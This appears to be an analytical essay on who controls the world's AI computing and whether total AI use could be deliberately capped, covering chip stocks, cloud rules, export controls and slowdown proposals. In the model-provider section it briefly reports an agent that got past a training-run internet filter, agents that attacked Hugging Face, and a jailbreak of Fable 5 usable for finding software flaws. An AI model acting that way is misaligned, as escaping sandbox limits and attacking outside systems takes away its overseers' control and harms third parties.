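Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with computing capacity equivalent to an estimated 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. xAI built it for its own models before SpaceX acquired the company. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to let Anthropic use all of it, and xAI's work continued on the newer Colossus 2.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was short of computing because it had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). xAI said Anthropic would use the chips to increase capacity for Claude subscribers.

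The agreement increased Anthropic's computing capacity by nearly a quarter from its level at the end of 2025, without adding any chips to the world's stock. SpaceX's own AI developers gave up about 45% of the capacity they had used at that date. Contracts can therefore change who uses the chips much faster than construction can.

SpaceX still owns and operates the site, so it controls the hardware and the power supply. Anthropic decides which models run there, who may use them and how strict the rate limits are. According to a SpaceX stock market filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. With that notice, SpaceX could take the chips back for its own models, or Anthropic could leave if it found cheaper ones.

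Outside investors own a share of the Colossus 2 data centre, SpaceX runs it, and Anthropic rents some of its capacity. An investor can have a claim on a data centre's income without any say in which models it runs.

### China's stock

Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* The newsletter adds up four sources:

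| Source of computing | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

A ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing China's models need, also came to about 2.8 million. The two authors worked independently, but both methods are so uncertain that the close agreement may be luck.

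Including chips rented abroad, China's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. The rented chips belong to other companies, among them Oracle, so some are already counted in the hyperscalers' 71%. Without them, China's own stock is about 1.8 million H100e, or 9%. This is close to an Epoch AI estimate based on customs records, in which about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

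The rented chips are the largest part of the total and the hardest to estimate. The American restrictions of November 2026 also target them, so Chinese companies could lose access to many of these chips even if the chips all stay in their current data centres.

Measuring capacity in H100 equivalents (H100e) may understate how well China can serve users. China has legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. Together they count as only 224,000 H100e because the H20 has little arithmetic power, but its high memory bandwidth suits it to inference. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference.

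Chinese-designed chips have also relied on foreign manufacturers. TSMC made about 3 million logic dies for Huawei, which ordered them through another Chinese company in breach of export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that these dies have the combined computing power of about 1 million H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate for all the Huawei chips in its count is lower, at 700,000 H100 equivalents, so most of Huawei's stock may have come from TSMC.

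Chinese sites are also smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 81,000 H100e in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. This is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

A shortage of memory will probably limit China's computing capacity for several years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But by 2028 Nvidia should also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte, up from almost three times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power, compared with 22 times in the last quarter of 2025. China's share of new computing power might therefore fall even if its memory production increases greatly.

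### How the shares are moving

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of the world's running AI computing at the end of 2025, and their share has been rising. Epoch AI's illustration supposes that they start at 20% and that their computing power grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock triples every year, as it did in 2025. After t years their share is

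20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

It reaches 40% after about 2.4 years (ln 2 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3)), which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5, and just over 80% after five years.

When the two companies reach 40% depends mostly on the gap between their growth rate and the world's. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year and theirs still grows fourfold, they get there in a year and a half. If they slow to threefold, it takes almost four years. Starting from 15% instead of 20% adds a year to Epoch AI's original calculation.

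OpenAI expects its growth to slow somewhat. It internally forecasts data-centre capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. With computing power per watt improving by about a third a year, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If Anthropic grew at the same rate and the world's stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the two companies' combined share would again double in about two and a half years.

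Their share can't pass 100%, and in Epoch AI's illustration they would reach that limit after 5.6 years. They would have to slow to the growth rate of the world's stock by then, and probably sooner, because other users would pay to keep some of the chips.

Ownership of computing may become less concentrated even as its use becomes more concentrated. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell, and most of the growth came from other customers. The largest AI developers also want their own chips. Broadcom's outlook for Anthropic is 5 gigawatts of chips in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, according to Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026*. Anthropic's whole fleet was about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

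Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects such developers to run their own data centres and become much like hyperscalers, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. He has an interest in saying so, since Broadcom sells them the chips. But a developer that runs its own data centre may still lease the chips in it, as Anthropic does under its first deal with Broadcom.

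## Whether total AI use could be capped on purpose

Total AI use grew in 2026 despite chip shortages and rate limits. A deliberate cap on total use would have to hold even as demand and the supply of chips kept growing.

### What a throttle needs

A throttle has to cover most AI use. If a cap covers a share s of all use and cuts that share by a fraction c, the total initially falls by

s × c

The five hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity. If they also accounted for the same share of AI use, halving their own use would reduce the total by about 35.5%. To halve the total, they would have to cut their own use by about 70%. A group that accounted for only half of all use would have to stop serving anyone to achieve the same reduction.

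A cap also needs a unit of measurement. A cap on tokens would lead customers to use larger models to get more out of each token, so the chips could stay as busy as before. A cap on chip-hours would avoid this problem, but better software would let companies do more work in each chip-hour.

A company can limit the use of its own AI service as far as its contracts allow, but only a government can impose the same limit on every company. A government's power is mostly limited to companies within its borders and foreign companies that depend on its country's technology. Without a government order, rival companies would have to agree on a limit and trust each other to keep to it.

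To last, a cap also has to be a fixed amount of computing capacity, not a share of it. If a rule kept half of all chips idle, total use would halve on the first day but return to its old level within eight or nine months, because the number of chips is growing 2.5- to 3-fold a year. If governments instead fixed the cap at half of today's capacity and the number of chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, only 8% of the chips could run after two years. Companies would probably stop buying chips long before that, unless they expected the cap to fail.

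### The case for computing as a lever

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing is easier to control than the other things AI developers need, such as data, algorithms and skilled people. They give four reasons:

- Large clusters are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs buildings, cooling and permits.
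- Owners can exclude others from a chip, in the extreme case by unplugging it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, but two people can't use the same computing power at the same time.
- Computing is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up their rated speed.
- A few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

Controls on AI chips could also leave ordinary computers unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

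Training is easier to control than use, because training a leading model takes a huge cluster, while running one copy of the finished model may take only a few dozen chips. Sastry and colleagues think regulating every copy in use is neither feasible nor desirable, and they expect controls on computing to work worst for small deployments of models that anyone can download.

That limitation matters less for a throttle than for other kinds of control, such as preventing a single dangerous use, which requires finding every copy of a model that could be involved. A model on a laptop adds almost nothing to total use, so a throttle only has to reach large data centres, as long as most AI use runs there.

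### Model providers

A model provider has the most detailed information. It knows how many tokens each customer uses on each model, and it can change a quota or withdraw a model within hours.

The clearest example came on 12 June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic removed both models for everyone and announced this the same day.

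The Department of Commerce issued the order under its powers over exports, citing national security but giving no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that people could use to find flaws in software. The company replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Customers got the models back on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. A government had kept a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market for 19 days. But customers could still use all of Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors. The order targeted only foreigners, and a future one might not require a complete shutdown if companies could identify them. In its guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig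 advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality.

OpenAI restricted some of its own AI use that September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with inference in which those models use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Even on the broadest reading, the pause didn't cover chat without tools or any use of OpenAI's older models. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, but that pause restricted training rather than use.

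No single provider accounts for most AI use. At the end of 2025, even OpenAI was probably using only 5 to 7% of the world's running chips to serve its users. That is 44% of its total share, which was 11 to 15%.

If a provider cuts back, its chips may not sit idle. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and if they gave some up, the owners could rent them to a company that runs open-weight models. A cap on providers would therefore have to include the smaller companies that sell access to such models, or a second cap would have to apply to the chips themselves.

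### Cloud operators

Cloud operators can limit access to their chips, whichever model runs on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that operators keep records of large customers' computing, verify who those customers are and, in some cases, cut off those that break the rules. It compares these duties with those of airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse some of them boarding, and of banks, which keep records to prevent money laundering.

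Much of the information needed to enforce a cap already exists. Operators often bill by the chip-hour, so they know how much computing each customer uses. They can probably also distinguish training from inference, because a cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, whereas a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. An operator would need access to a customer's code and data to find out what the customer's model does or what data it learned from.

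To cap volume, the operator only has to know who the customer is, how many chip-hours it uses and whether it is serving users. The operator could then suspend a customer almost at once, though without a government order it might first have to give the notice its contract requires. The five hyperscalers and CoreWeave own about three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity, so rules for these six companies would cover most of it.

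However, Heim and colleagues designed their scheme to supervise the development of leading models. It applies only to customers whose work costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and its definition of a computing provider excludes services that offer a ready-made model. The proposed thresholds count the operations used to train one model, while a cap on total use needs a monthly limit for every company that serves users.

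They also consider international adoption essential, because AI companies could otherwise move to countries with weaker oversight. The same rules would have to apply to AI companies that own their data centres, which could otherwise avoid them by describing their use as internal.

The US government adopted part of this approach in November 2026, when it restricted remote access to advanced chips. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. The unit measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed, and 12 million units equal about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote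 Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Unlike most export rules, this one can apply to chips that data centres abroad have already installed. If a foreign data centre later starts renting them to a restricted customer above the threshold, it needs a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get one. Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers, and Katten warns that if the data centre refuses to answer, the government will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

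The Commerce Department may not have had the power to issue the rule. Its export bureau had previously advised that export regulations don't cover providing computing capacity as a service. It had also supported a bill to extend its authority, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A government that wanted to cap all customers' use, foreign and domestic, would probably need a new law.

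The rule limits who may rent chips but has little effect on how many run. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about one million H100e abroad, which is only 5% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

### Chip supply

Governments could also limit the number of chips that factories make. Sastry and colleagues discuss a production quota as one way to slow AI progress. Only a few countries host the chip designers, TSMC's factories and the companies that make chip factory equipment, and those countries could enforce a quota that would affect nearly all new AI chips.

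A quota on chip production would take effect slowly because existing chips would keep running. At recent growth rates, the world would have about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026 and add 83 million in 2027. If a quota halved 2027 production, the total would still grow to 1.8 times its size that year. Even if production stopped, the existing chips would run until they wore out, and better software could raise their output.

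Sastry and colleagues expect a quota to raise the price of computing, which would hurt those who can barely afford it now. Chipmakers would oppose it and invest less in factories. If governments later lifted the quota, production could take years to recover.

As an alternative, they describe a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments buy most or all of the newest chips at market prices and decide when to sell or lease them. The reserve might review its policy every six months. It could, for example, fill half of all orders and keep the chips for the other half. Chipmakers would still have a reason to build factories because they could sell everything they made.

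The world was spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres in 2026. If chips account for about three quarters of that, as they do in Anthropic's financing deals, holding half of a year's chips in reserve would cost about $375 billion. The chips would also lose value while the reserve held them, unless it could rent them out for other work. Sastry and colleagues warn that officials could misuse such power over a whole technology. They also note that a reserve would slow AI progress without reversing it, since existing chips would remain in use.

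The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer than any other measure to a cap on computing by volume. For dozens of countries, including India, Israel and Poland, it limited the total processing performance of the chips that operators in each country could acquire without special authorisation. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this to the Allied powers' rationing system in the First World War.

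Companies were supposed to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025, but the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The department formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. Even with full enforcement, the rule would have left the United States and its closest allies almost unrestricted. The United States had received about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, so most AI use would have been outside the cap.

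### Electricity

Utilities already meter data centres' power use, and governments are beginning to ask for more information. In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to report their power use and imports of AI chips, according to The Vanguard USA.

Cutting electricity would have the widest reach of the four methods within any one country. It would affect open-weight and commercial models alike, whoever owned the chips. It could work within minutes, and grid operators can already disconnect large customers in an emergency to prevent a blackout. A permanent limit on AI would need a different legal basis, and sites with their own generators could keep running unless the limit covered those too.

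Electricity is a poor measure of AI use, however. A meter at the edge of a site can't separate AI from the other computing that many data centres host. An operator that loses half its power will also switch off the least efficient chips first. Suppose half of a site's power goes to old chips and half to new ones that do twice as much work per watt. If the operator switches off the old chips, the site can still do two thirds of its original work. If computing per watt keeps improving by about a third a year, the operator could make up for the whole cut in about two and a half years by replacing chips.

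A company can also keep serving its customers by stopping training. If 44% of its computing serves users, it can lose half its power or chips and still answer every request. A cap on chips or electricity would then slow the development of new models long before it reduced the use of existing ones.

### Proposals to slow development

The main proposals of 2026 target AI development. That summer, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter is about how fast AI systems help build their successors, so it covers research and training but not public use.

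Amodei made a similar proposal on 12 September 2026 in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called on AI companies to give independent evaluators permanent access to their systems. He also called on companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on "unchecked AI progress", and on democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Companies would take the time to test their most capable models before releasing them or using them to train new ones. He doesn't want to halt training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The testing could delay the use of new models, but it would not cap the use of existing ones.

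Elon Musk endorsed the essay but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would restrict inference but not training. It would reduce total use only if customers used the older models less than they would have used the new ones.

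The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, worked out more specific rules for slowing development in the United States. Its simplest option is a temporary pause during which companies may use their computing only to serve outside customers. A longer-lasting version would require them to spend at least 70% of their computing on customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors inside the companies would check the split. Another option would ban companies from using their newest models in AI research for about nine months, and a fourth would limit the overall risk a company may create.

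The rules on computing shares would probably increase AI use. If OpenAI raised the share of its chips that serve users from 44% to 70%, it could handle about 1.6 times as many requests. The increase is intentional, because AI Futures Project wants companies to keep earning revenue while development slows.

One of its fallback plans would cut use sharply. If countries agreed on a pause before preparing ways to check how the others were using their chips, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. This comes close to a deliberate cap on total use, but the group treats it as a costly substitute for better verification. It also expects that a long agreement would leave countries with a large stock of chips that weren't being used to develop more capable AI. If the agreement then collapsed, they could use those chips to develop it very rapidly.

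The governments that would have to agree showed little interest in September. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

### Rivals and competition law

A company that limits itself gives its rivals an advantage. Sastry and colleagues make this objection to one-sided slowdowns in development, and it's even stronger for limits on use. If a company with 10% of all AI use halved its service, total use would fall by 5%. If capacity were tripling each year, the other companies would add enough to replace that loss in less than three weeks.

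In a severe shortage, rivals might have no spare chips, so a cut by one company would reduce total use until new chips arrived or someone else rented the company's unused ones. A country can restrain its own companies for longer when the restraint applies to AI development. AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped development, China would need about a year to catch up. Restraint on use has no comparable delay, since many customers can change providers within a day.

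Rivals could avoid this problem by cutting back together, but they might break competition law. Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow development can count as a restriction of output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A joint cap on use would restrict output even more plainly. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss joint limits.

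Legal suspicion of a cap is justified because a cap could be profitable. Suppose the five hyperscalers halve their use and the total falls by 35.5%. If customers respond weakly to price (an ε of 0.5 in the earlier rebound formula), the price of AI would rise 2.4-fold, and the five would earn 20% more revenue while selling half as much. With an ε of 1.5, the price would rise by only about a third, and they would lose a third of their revenue.

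Critics made the same point about limits on development. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic and other large companies from new competitors. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues that Amodei's promise to accept evaluators is credible because it requires Anthropic to spend money and give up secrecy, whereas shared limits would also bind its competitors.

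A law would remove the need for a private agreement. The paper *Coordinated Pausing* describes several ways for developers to stop work when tests find dangerous capabilities, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty. It names competition law as a particular obstacle. A legal duty to pause would largely avoid that obstacle, as would a legal cap on use, because each company would be obeying the state. But a law can favour the companies that helped to write it, and it doesn't bind companies abroad.

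### Open-weight models and foreign chips

Nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. An H100 server with eight chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the 500 gigabytes of parameters in Kimi K2.6. If Anthropic and OpenAI limited their services, many customers could switch to a company with a few such servers.

Open-weight models can replace commercial AI only to the extent that there are chips to run them, so a cap on chips would limit their use too. The more serious problem is chips outside the cap, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute".

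The largest stock of chips that an American-led cap might miss is China's own, about 9% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The US government has tried to extend its authority even to Chinese-designed chips. In May 2025 it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules, according to Mondaq. The warning may deter a company that does business in the United States, but it won't stop a Chinese company that has Beijing's support.

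A cap could also make the stock of chips outside it grow faster. Sastry and colleagues expect denying chips to China to strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeded, the existing makers' dominance would no longer be enough to enforce a cap. For several years, though, a shortage of memory will probably limit how much of the lost AI use China could replace.

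### How long a cut would last

The growth of uncovered chips determines how soon a cap stops reducing the total. Suppose the five hyperscalers halve their use and hold it there, while everyone else's grows threefold a year. Total use returns to its old level when

0.71 × 0.5 + 0.29 × 3ᵗ = 1

which gives

t = ln(0.645 ÷ 0.29) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.73 years

or a little under nine months.

This assumes that use is proportional to the chips each group owns, that the other owners had no spare capacity at the start, and that customers can take their work to any of them. It also assumes that the hyperscalers cut the services people use rather than training. The table changes one part of the example at a time, except in the last row, where both the coverage and the growth rate differ.

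| Change to the example | Months until the total recovers |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| The others grow 2.5-fold a year | 10.5 |
| The others grow 1.5-fold a year | 23.7 |
| The five stop all use | 13.5 |
| The five halve their use once, then grow threefold a year again | 4.8 |
| The others get all new chips | 3.3 |
| The cap covers everything except China's own 9% | 19.7 |
| The same, with China's stock growing twofold a year | 31.2 |

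A cap can still hold AI use down after the total has recovered. After nine months, use would be only 45% of what it would have been without the cap.

Whether that gap lasts depends on who gets the new chips. If the hyperscalers can't use more chips, they have little reason to buy them, and chipmakers will look for other customers. In the example where the other owners get all the new chips, the world's chip stock still triples each year. Total use recovers in 3.3 months, and the loss soon becomes small compared with the total. A cap on today's owners would therefore also need a limit on new owners or on chip production.

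### Which uses would continue

A limit on total AI use doesn't determine which uses stop. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip quota would give a government no control over who gets the chips, except that higher prices would drive some buyers out. Companies would then drop the work that earned the least per unit of computing, much as they did in the 2026 shortage.

This makes a volume cap badly suited to preventing the most dangerous uses. For example, Sastry and colleagues note that models predicting protein shapes can produce useful results with very little computing. Using a future biological model to look for a new pathogen might take so little chip time that even a severe cap would not affect it. The cap would mainly reduce high-volume work such as coding agents and video.

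A cap on total use would fit better if the aim were to give people more time to adjust to AI at work, because that problem depends on how much AI is used. Even then, a government would probably want exceptions for hospitals or scientific research. The remote-access rule already has an exception for commercial recommender systems.

Every exception requires someone to find out what the chips are being used for. Cloud operators can't learn this from their billing records, so model providers, which receive the requests, would have to do most of the checking. Anthropic already required 30-day storage of customers' data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks. A throttle that favoured some uses would need similar records from every large provider, and people would have to accept having their AI use checked.
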